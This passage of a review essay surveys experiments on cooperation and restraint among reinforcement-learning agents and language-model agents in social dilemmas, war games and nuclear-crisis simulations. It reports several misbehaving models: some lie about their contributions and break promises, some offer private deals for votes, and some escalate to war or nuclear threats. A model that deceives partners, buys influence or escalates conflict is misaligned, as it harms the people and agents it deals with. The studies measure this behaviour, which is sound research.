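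The experiment shows that selfish agents will enforce a rule if enforcing it is profitable. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because a poisonous berry harms mainly the agent that eats it, and the berries regrow so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. The environment also handles the hardest part of enforcement by setting the rule, marking every offender without error, and taking the bounty from the offender. Even then, each successful punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points.

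In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn what the group disapproves of from a record they can all see. The record covers every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and shows what the potential target looked like and whether it was zapped. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given neighbour. The agents do not need to see each other's rewards.

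The agents also earn an intrinsic reward for zapping a neighbour that the classifier predicts the group will punish, and incur an intrinsic penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping any other neighbour. The experiment therefore combines an institution with a built-in motive to punish along with the group. This motive includes no concern for the neighbours' rewards or for the state of the commons.

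The researchers tested these agents in two games that require both effort and agreement:

- In **Allelopathic Harvest**, sixteen agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. Every agent would sooner eat than plant.
- In **Clean Up with Startup Problem**, there are two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if agents mostly clean the same kind.

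An agent's colour shows what work it last did, and an agent that has only been eating usually looks grey. A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

In both games, groups with the classifier and the added motive earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the penalties. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour came to fill more than half the patches on average. The number of zaps rose in Clean Up and did not fall in Allelopathic Harvest. The groups therefore improved because agents zapped different neighbours, such as those that had done no work or planted the wrong colour.

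Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to appear early in training. Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than the baseline but worse than agents with the full public record.

Success can also undermine a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through, because with continued training the collective return rose sharply and then declined. They suggest that once agents stop free-riding, the classifier gets no more examples of agents being punished for it and may stop classifying it as wrong, so free-riding returns. Another possibility is that agents still zapping at random hit some cooperators, and the classifier learned to recommend punishing them. A bounty might be vulnerable in a similar way, since enforcers in a group that fully obeys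 its taboo have no bounties to collect and no practice at enforcing it.

### Reputation

Instead of giving up some of their own payoff to punish a defector, agents can refuse to help it, which saves them the effort of helping. This works only if they know who has defected. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) gave each of 500 selfish Q-learners a good or bad reputation and paired them at random for single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player saw both reputations before choosing. A central rule, or social norm, then updated each player's reputation based on its action and its partner's reputation.

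| Norm | Cooperates with good | Defects on good | Cooperates with bad | Defects on bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

The two successful norms are the only ones in the table that give a good reputation to a player that refuses to help a partner with a bad one. Under Image Score, a player that refuses to help a known defector looks like a defector, so punishing still harms its reputation. Under Stern Judging, the player keeps its good reputation and avoids the payoff loss from helping. This is probably the best of the replies to the objection about enforcement, because it needs neither a motive to punish nor a bounty.

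At first, players that discriminated by reputation competed with players that always defected. Once enough players discriminated, the population moved quickly to cooperation. Stern Judging needed fewer discriminating players than Simple Standing to reach that point. The learning algorithm also mattered, which may explain why earlier researchers were more pessimistic. Anastassacos and colleagues found in 2021 that reputation alone did not lead simple learners to cooperate.

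A good reputation can also be a motive in itself. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, describe earlier work by McKee and colleagues in which agents earned intrinsic reward for a good reputation, and their groups became better coordinated. In Chiva Gil's design, selfish agents use reputation only as information, because it helps them earn more.

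### Agents unsure which game they are in

Orzan and colleagues tested reputation and an intrinsic reward separately and together, which comes close to a direct comparison between structure and motive. Two players, drawn from a pool of ten, each have 4 coins and either keep them or pay them into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by f and splits it equally. Paying in costs a player 4 coins and returns 2f, so the value of f determines what kind of game it is:

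| Multiplier f | Both pay in | Neither pays in | One pays in (payer, keeper) | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 each | 4 each | 1, 5 | Competitive: paying in is wasteful |
| 1 | 4 each | 4 each | 2, 6 | Boundary: the group gains nothing by paying in |
| 1.5 | 6 each | 4 each | 3, 7 | Social dilemma |
| 3.5 | 14 each | 4 each | 7, 11 | Cooperative: paying in benefits the payer too |

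The reputation system used Stern Judging, except that reputations did not change in games with f below 1. The intrinsic reward, which made up nine-tenths of an agent's total reward, was the amount the agent would expect to earn against a partner that behaved as it did. This reward involves no concern for the partner, but in effect it depends on what would happen if everyone acted as the agent does.

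When players knew f, reputation helped more. Without reputation or the intrinsic reward, simple Q-learners defected in the social dilemma. They cooperated steadily with reputation and about half the time with the intrinsic reward. Deep Q-learners cooperated 78 per cent of the time without either mechanism, perhaps because they trained on a wider range of cooperative games than of competitive ones. Reputation raised that rate further, but the intrinsic reward made no difference.

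The researchers then added enough noise to the players' observations of f that the dilemma looked like a cooperative game about 40 per cent of the time and like a competitive one about as often. The table shows how often deep Q-learners contributed.

| Multiplier f | f known, no help | Noisy, no help | Noisy, reputation | Noisy, intrinsic reward | Noisy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
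| 1 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Noise greatly reduced cooperation even in the cooperative game, where contributing was in selfish players' own interest. Reputation and the intrinsic reward each restored some of the lost cooperation. Orzan and colleagues describe their effects as similar, but the intrinsic reward produced more cooperation at every value of f. Given the reported spread between runs, its lead over reputation in the dilemma would pass an ordinary significance test, but not the very strict one they used. At f = 0.5, the extra cooperation meant more waste, because every contribution there makes the pair poorer.

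Reputation had more effect when players knew which game they were in, and the motive had more effect when they didn't. The comparison somewhat favours reputation, because the system that assigned reputations always had access to the true f. A real system would sometimes lack this information and give agents bad reputations for not cooperating in games where cooperation was pointless.

Orzan and colleagues also replaced some learners with "steering agents" that always followed the norm. With reputation and a pool made up half of steering agents, cooperation in the dilemma rose from 33 to 64 per cent, though some of that increase may be the steering agents' own contributions. Wasteful contributions at f = 0.5 also rose, from 22 to 34 per cent. Adding the intrinsic reward cut the waste to 15 per cent, with cooperation in the dilemma at 71 per cent. With many norm-followers present, reputation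 and the intrinsic reward together worked better than reputation alone.

### Honest records and equal strength

Nearly all these institutions rely on accurate information about what agents did. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much accuracy they need. Suppose a player on record as defecting pays the other x points. Let p be the chance that a real defection goes on record and q the chance that cooperation goes on record as defection by mistake. Cooperating is the better choice, whatever the other player does, if

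(p − q)x > 1.

With perfect records, any payment above 1 is enough. If the record shows 90 per cent of defections but also wrongly lists 30 per cent of cooperators as defectors, the payment has to exceed about 1.67. If it lists cooperators as defectors as often as it lists actual defectors, no payment is large enough. The same formula covers unreliable enforcement, since a recorded defection that leads to no payment has the same effect as an unrecorded one.

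An agent so strong that nobody can collect from it is in effect a player with p = 0. It faces the original Prisoner's Dilemma and will exploit a partner whose promises are still binding. None of these experiments tested such an agent. In the worlds with beams, every agent had the same beam, and every signed contract bound all parties equally. The closest case is in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where a single armed agent guarded only its own territory.

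Structural realists can cite the contract experiments as support, since an enforcer changed how selfish agents behaved without changing their motives. But the experimenters supplied that enforcer and made it impartial, and no agent had to give up anything to maintain it. States under anarchy would have to build an enforcer themselves, and the strongest states would gain the least from submitting to it.

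## Language-model agents: dispositions against situations

The agents described so far began by acting at random and learned everything from the rewards of the game. A language model has habits before it plays, because its developer has trained it to predict human writing and then to behave as a helpful assistant. An experimenter describes a game to it in words and asks for a move. The model's network does not change during play, though it can read a record of the earlier rounds. Any restraint it shows in the first round therefore comes either from its training or from the description of the game.

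Researchers can therefore roughly separate disposition from structure. Consistent differences between models that play the same game from the same prompt (the text that describes the game) come from the models, while differences in one model's play across versions of a game come from the versions. The first comparison is weaker because a disposition here is only a tendency to act in a certain way, which may reflect something like a motive but may also reflect a misreading of the rules or poor arithmetic.

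### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, made both comparisons in a simple game. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking an agent that does nothing is best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while the other attacks. This is the order of T, R, P and S in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program stops after ten periods, but the agents do not know this.

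Three variants each changed one feature. One added a third player, another announced that there would be exactly ten periods, and the last let the agents send public messages. Four models each played 20 games of the original and of each variant, 320 in all. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
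| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

A third player and a known end made every model more warlike. Messages made every model more peaceful except Sonnet, which had no wars even without them. The models also differed greatly from one another. The model accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation among the 16 combinations in the table, the version of the game for 34 per cent, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. These shares would change with other models or versions, so they do not show which cause is stronger in general.

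Sonnet never attacked at baseline, but all of its games with a known end finished in war. Baseline tests alone would have made it look peaceful.

GPT-5 justified first strikes as a way to avoid the worst payoff, which this report counts as fear. If payoffs add up over the periods and take the earlier values (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an agent that expects two periods of peace earns 6 by waiting and 4 by a surprise attack, so it has no reason to attack if it trusts its rival. The baseline game is then a Stag Hunt, and GPT-5 behaved like the states in Jervis's account that want peace but can't rely on it.

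With a known end, the models often reasoned by backward induction. In the last period there is no future to protect, so both sides attack. Knowing this, neither has a reason to wait in the period before, and so on back to the start. Sixty of the 80 wars in this version began in the first period. But the argument does not quite fit a game that ends when someone attacks. If P is 1.5, an agent that attacks in period 9 earns 4, while one that waits and fights in period 10 earns 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Peace until the last period is then an equilibrium, and the prompt's ranking does not rule it out. The models were trained on a great deal of game theory and realist writing, so in some of these wars they may have repeated a familiar argument instead of working out the incentives.

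With a third player, the share of players who attacked rose from 49 per cent at baseline to 62 per cent, so having one more potential attacker does not fully explain the increase in war.

When agents could send messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, compared with 51 of 52 at baseline. Agents could not read each other's messages until the next period, so reading them cannot have caused the fall in first-period wars. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more willing to wait, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game seem friendlier.

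### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts more weight on the actors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced what they would do and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a score that the models did not see, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full strategic war.

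Payne concludes that the actors' characteristics outweighed structural incentives. The main evidence comes from a scenario about an alliance's credibility, which different pairs played once each.

| Pair | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 | 40 |

Yet GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a crisis had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest levels was 175, and it lost every game against the other models. With one, the median was 900, and it won 75 per cent of its games. Claude's share of wins fell, from all its games without a deadline to a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation raised its action above the level it had chosen.

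Payne counts this reversal against structural realism as well, because the two powers' capabilities had not changed. This is a fair objection to a theory concerned only with the distribution of power. But a deadline is part of the situation, not the actor, and a known end had a similar effect on the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

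The prompts also partly assigned the models' characters. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and a scenario about a rising power included a warning that its opportunity might not come again. A model that took risks in these roles may only have been acting as the role required.

None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The absence of concessions could be a common result of training, or a response to a contest that always produced a winner.

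The two studies differ on which models are peaceful. Anthropic's model was the most restrained in Chupilkin's game, but in Payne's crises Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its games. OpenAI's GPT-5 started wars in nearly every game of Chupilkin's study, while GPT-5.2 was the most passive model in Payne's crises without deadlines. The studies used different model versions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect a model that is restrained in one game to be restrained in another.

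Feedback can also change how aggressive agents are, even when the goal and rules stay the same. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control ten agents in Gathering and revised them three times. In one condition, the models saw only the average reward per agent after each attempt. In the other, they also saw measures of equality, sustainability and peace, but were still told to maximise the reward. Programs written with the reward alone included elaborate combat routines, while those written with the extra measures divided the map into territories and left the agents no reason to shoot.

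The rewards hardly differed (3.47 against 3.53 for Claude, and 4.58 against 4.59 for Gemini). All ten agents ran the same program, so an attack could only move apples from one copy to another and waste time. The combat routines were therefore a mistaken way of pursuing the goal, not a response to temptation. In Cleanup, where it was harder to tell from the reward alone what had gone wrong, the extra measures raised rewards by 20 per cent for Claude and 54 per cent for Gemini.

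### Survival and scarcity

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up a scarce resource. Five small language models each have a store of energy and spend some on every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. The amount is

0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters),

so 1,000 tokens use 30 units of energy for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9. The models earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, and split the reward if several answer the same question correctly. A model that runs out of energy stops playing unless another donates some.

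The experiment varied both the stated motive and the structure of the environment. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the group's total energy in the cooperative condition. They ran both conditions under the basic rules and several variants, including one that halved the jobs per day from 12 to 6 and another that added a low-cost way to sabotage others.

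Changing the goal in one line of the prompt was enough to produce large sacrifices. Models given the cooperative goal donated energy to revive others, sometimes giving up their own survival to do so. Models given the competitive goal rarely sabotaged others directly, but they did make self-serving recommendations to other models. The smaller models coped unexpectedly well when jobs were scarce.

The experiment tested the shortage of jobs and the sabotage option in separate variants, so it can't show whether scarcity makes attack more tempting, as it did for the learners that Leibo and colleagues trained in Gathering. Hansen and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work. In one study, the pressure to survive made models compete too hard in a debate, while in another it made a simulated society more cooperative.

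### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Language models look much steadier when restraint means contributing to a common cost. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise enough money to avert a disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses all of it with probability p.

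An equal share of the target is 20 units. If all six players contribute it, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by meeting the target only when p is above one half. When p is zero, there is no disaster to avert, so a contribution benefits nobody.

The table shows the average amount each player paid in groups where every player was the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral language and stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

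| Model | No risk | Average at 10% and 90% risk | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

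Four of the five models paid about as much when there was no risk as when there was. Self-interest, regard for others and the game's incentives all fail to explain this, since the money was simply lost. Huynh and colleagues call it a default, which amounts to a habit of paying one's share when the game has a target and a pool. Human groups playing by the same rules responded more to risk, reaching the target in half their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

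Removing two phrases that hinted at an equal split did not lower any model's contributions, and neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk. Stating a selfish goal had a much larger effect, but with that goal only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. A strong dislike of risk might explain why Claude and Gemini still contributed 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

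When the researchers asked them separately which strategy would earn more on average, three of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) mostly gave the right answer. Their answers changed as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

The models did respond to the other players. In games with five programmed partners, the kind of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the level of risk explained at most 5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 4.5 units over a whole game when its partners always paid the maximum. But their responses were often poor. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying large amounts after the target was met or out of reach.

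### Which models selection favours

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of its copies fell just short of the target. The same pattern also made mixed groups fail. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used the recorded payoffs to calculate which models would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. The result depended on population size. In a population of six, all at one table, selection favoured Qwen. With 30 agents mixed at random into tables of six, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. This shift appeared in populations as small as seven or eight.

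A simplified example shows why. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent, five players pay 20 each, and the sixth pays 18. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. Each of the five expects to keep 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and the sixth expects to keep 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. The players can compare themselves only with one another, so the five copy the sixth, which caused the failure but did slightly better. In a population of 30 with one such player, a player that pays its full share meets it in only 5 of 29 cases and earns 20 otherwise, an average of about 16.9. The short-payer still earns 2.2, so nobody has a reason to copy it.

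In the smaller population, selection also made the group worse off. At 90 per cent risk, groups of the models that selection favoured would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. Competition here replaced a restrained disposition with a less restrained one, which gives structural realism some support, but the restrained disposition won in the larger population, which was also competitive. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, so the calculation does not identify a generally fitter model.

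Other researchers, cited by Huynh and colleagues, found that the unit of selection also matters. Prompts that evolved through competition between individual agents collapsed into defection, while those that evolved through competition between groups stayed cooperative.

### Telling a model to be cooperative or selfish

The simplest way to give a language model a social motive is to name one in the prompt. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" to the prompt for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of five models played copies of itself in five languages, for 10,000 games in all. The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the dilemma unchanged.

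The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. In the first column, no payoff was larger than 1.

| Model | Small payoffs | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

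With small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Claude and Gemini cooperated less under that instruction once the payoffs were larger, as expected, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every payoff size. Payoff size also mattered apart from the instructions, with Grok's overall cooperation rate ranging from 27 to 91 per cent across sizes.

Han and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that a model mistakes the payoffs, which were penalties, for rewards. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both choose option B and 6 if both choose option A, so the researchers count B as cooperation. If the numbers were rewards, they would form a Prisoner's Dilemma with the options swapped, because B would earn more whatever the other player did (10 against 6, or 2 against 0), while both players would do better if they both chose A. A selfish model that made this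 mistake would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts could easily lead to the error, because they list penalties but ask the player to maximise a reward. This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not explain why small numbers reverse the behaviour of Claude and Gemini. Still, a model that misunderstands the prompt could appear to have an odd social preference.

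More detailed instructions have worked better. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the orientations they had measured in human players. These orientations describe how a player trades its own reward against another's, the same idea that McKee and colleagues built into learners. The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever takes it gets 75 per cent and leaves the rest to the other player. The first player can take 30 immediately. If it passes, it gets only 20 if the second player takes the pot, but it can take 90 on its next turn if the second player also passes.

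Models with a more prosocial orientation were generally less likely to take the pot early. Their choices also came closer to those of the human players, with the average error falling by 25 per cent when both players got nothing if nobody took the pot, and by 36 per cent when the game ended with an equal split. Without an assigned orientation, play depended more on the model than on the ending, so disposition mattered more here than this difference in structure.

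These orientations may not be lasting properties of the models. When Saponara and colleagues measured models' orientations without assigning them one, the answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The models could play a prosocial or selfish part without having a stable preference of their own.

### Adding speech, a manager and elections

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, was an early test of how language models share a resource. Groups of agents tended to overuse the resource, and communication was critical to preserving it. All the agents had the same role. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added institutions one at a time, including a manager with power over the other agents.

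Five agents play the common-fund game described earlier. Each has 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier is 1.6, so each token contributed returns only 0.32 to the contributor. When all five agents were the same model, with no speech and no manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in 100 per cent of its decisions, GPT-4o in 99.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96, DeepSeek V3 in 64, Grok 3 in 16 and Qwen Plus in 0.

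This measure overstates how cooperative the cooperators were, since Claude got a perfect score by paying only 10 of its 20 tokens. The figures are also noisy, with five runs per condition. In a second experiment meant to have the same conditions, Gemini scored 55.5 per cent and Grok 4.5 per cent.

Public messages, or public and private messages together, raised average cooperation from 59 to 92 per cent. Claude's contributions doubled with public messages. Grok's cooperation rose to 95 per cent with both kinds of message, but Qwen reached only 62 per cent and often broke its promises. Private messages alone helped less, and Gemini cooperated less with them than with no messages.

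A manager changed the incentives more directly. It could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines, each token removing 3 from the target, and had a similar budget for rewards. An agent gains 20 − 6.4 = 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The manager can outweigh that gain by spending 5 tokens on a fine of 15. If the agent then contributes in full, the manager receives 6.4 more tokens in every later round. A selfish manager can therefore profit from fining free-riders, which removes the usual problem of finding someone willing to punish. But its budget covers only two such fines a round, so it couldn't deter four determined free-riders at once.

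With a manager, Grok cooperated in every round. Qwen's cooperation rose to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager, but it continued to lie about its contributions. Under managers from other model families, Qwen workers reached 91 to 95 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the identity of the workers matters more than that of the manager. This holds for Claude and Grok workers, who cooperated fully under any manager, but a manager from another family seems to have made a real difference for Qwen.

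The other members of the group could partly replace the manager. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating 99.5 per cent of the time without a manager. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, cooperation declined in the later rounds unless a manager was present.

The same rule change affected some models and not others. When the manager was given a wage of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals in return for votes, which they had never done before. Qwen's offers more than doubled, Claude's already high rate rose a little, and GPT-4o still made none. Hiding who had issued a punishment made Claude, GPT-4o and Grok slightly less honest about what they would contribute, while DeepSeek stayed honest throughout.

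Elections did little to discipline the managers. Groups of one model never voted a manager out, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections. Managers usually survived because challengers split the opposing vote. In practice, an enforcer the group chose was almost as permanent as one the experimenters imposed.

Sanctions do not always help language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a similar game in which every agent could fine every other, at the same rate of 3 points removed for each point spent. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, and the models that spent most on fines tended to show the largest falls. Two models never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change. These models were smaller than those of Seyedin and colleagues, so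 we can't attribute the contrast entirely to the difference between a single manager and a group of rivals who can all fine each other. The pattern does resemble the retaliation that may have ruined the envious agents in Commons Harvest.

### Other differences between the models

Models differ in how well they understand the games, so differences in their behaviour may not reflect differences in motive. Three of the eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested had less than a 23 per cent chance of passing a comprehension test written for human players. Closely related models can also behave in opposite ways. In Bin Tareaf's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-4B never cooperated and Qwen3-8B always did, though they belong to the same series.

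Details with no bearing on the game can matter as much as the incentives. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such extreme effects were uncommon. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a reliable effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to what the agents were told, such as a selfish persona or a moral description of the choices, did so in 56 of 111. A selfish persona ended cooperation completely in two of the models, an effect that Han and colleagues failed to get with small payoffs.

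Some models barely respond to incentives. Bin Tareaf tested this with a game in which a responder accepts or rejects an offered share of 100 points. Rejecting normally earns nothing, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that it earned 40 points. Only one of twelve models then rejected low offers and accepted those of 40 or more, as the new rules required. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. If such a model behaves the same after a rule change, that is weak evidence about whether structure matters to an agent that understands its situation.

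The samples are often small as well. Payne's alliance scenario has one game for each pair of models, and Chupilkin's percentages for each model and version are based on 20 games. Small gaps between models may well be due to chance, but the largest effects, such as Sonnet's change from no wars to 20 wars in 20 games, are too big to be.

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the strongest. Seyedin and colleagues tested the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, Chupilkin and Payne used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the newest OpenAI model in any of them is GPT-5.6 Luna. The OpenSocialJax experiments mentioned earlier use the newer GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger model might understand the payoffs better and drop some of the wasteful habits, but that could make it either more restrained or better at exploiting others. Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that models trained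 to reason step by step free-ride more in some public-goods games. Dispositions can also change quickly between versions. In the centipede game with a fair ending, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn on.

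## Whether trained restraint lasts, and what designers can choose

A developer that has trained a model to hold back will later retrain it, compare it with competing models and replace it. If agents that hold back less earn more, each of these steps could remove the restraint.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), considerate players disappear if players meet at random and copy whoever earns more. Suppose a fraction m of the population is considerate and always cooperates, while the rest are selfish and always defect. A considerate player earns 3m on average, and a selfish player earns 4m + (1 − m) = 1 + 3m, which is 1 point more whatever m is.

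Now suppose each player meets its own kind with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A considerate player then earns, on average, 3a − 1 more than a selfish player, so considerate players spread if a is above one-third. Only the pattern of meetings has changed, not the payoffs or the players' motives.

### Evolving a motive

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested this idea in Cleanup and Harvest. They let agents learn how to act on a fast timescale while the agents' motives evolved on a slow one:

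1. Five agents from a population of 50 play an episode. A very small neural network calculates each agent's intrinsic reward from a fading trace of every player's recent earnings.
2. The agents learn from many such episodes, with their motives fixed.
3. Once the agents have had time to learn, the program compares their fitness, a moving average of the extrinsic reward they earn. It copies the more successful agents over the less successful ones and makes small random changes to the copied motives.

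The small network could come to represent guilt, envy or simple pleasure in others' earnings, depending on its weights. Hughes and colleagues had chosen the weights for inequity aversion themselves, but the researchers here didn't choose the network's weights.

They compared several ways of grouping the agents. Under random matching, any five could play together. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In a third arrangement, the motives formed a separate population, and all five players in an episode received the same motive. The program scored that motive by the group's total return but still scored each policy by the individual agent's return.

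| Evolved motive | Matching | Collective return in Cleanup | Collective return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Separate for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Separate for each agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

The two best arrangements did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. Assortative matching achieved nothing without a social motive, and a separately evolved motive achieved little without assortative matching. With random matching, the evolved motives tended to be selfish, as the calculation above predicts.

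A shared motive avoids the problem because selfish players never play against generous ones. A selfish motive makes all five players selfish, and the group's low return then counts against that motive. In the calculation, a equals 1.

The game also influenced which motive evolved. Wang and colleagues found that agents in Cleanup evolved a simple motive, which was to treat others' earnings as rewarding. The motive that evolved in Harvest was more complex, perhaps because agents there also had to stop others from overusing the orchard.

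These results support a structural explanation of motives, but the structure that mattered was who met whom and whose success counted, both of which the experimenters controlled, rather than scarcity, group size or any other rule of the game. In Cleanup, they measured cooperativeness by how much an agent had cleaned, a reliable signal that agents outside a simulation might fake. In Harvest, they measured it by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at picking apples, or that others had fined heavily, also counted as cooperative. The published error bands show differences between agents in a population, not between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably altruism would evolve again.

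The evolved language-model prompts from the previous section followed the same pattern, staying cooperative only when groups competed with each other. A company that runs a fleet of identical agents and judges them by their joint results is close to the shared arrangement. An open market where agents from many companies meet, and each company keeps whatever earns it the most, is closer to random matching with separate motives.

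### Favouring relatives

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) made each agent's reward depend more on the payoffs of agents like itself, rather than changing who meets whom. Each agent has a string of artificial genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus the other agents' payoffs, each weighted by h, the share of genes it has in common with that agent.

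If an agent loses c by cooperating and the other agent gains b, cooperation is the better choice when hb > c. This matches Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a trait for helping relatives can spread if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player, so agents in it should cooperate if they share more than a third of their genes. The threshold for a is also one third.

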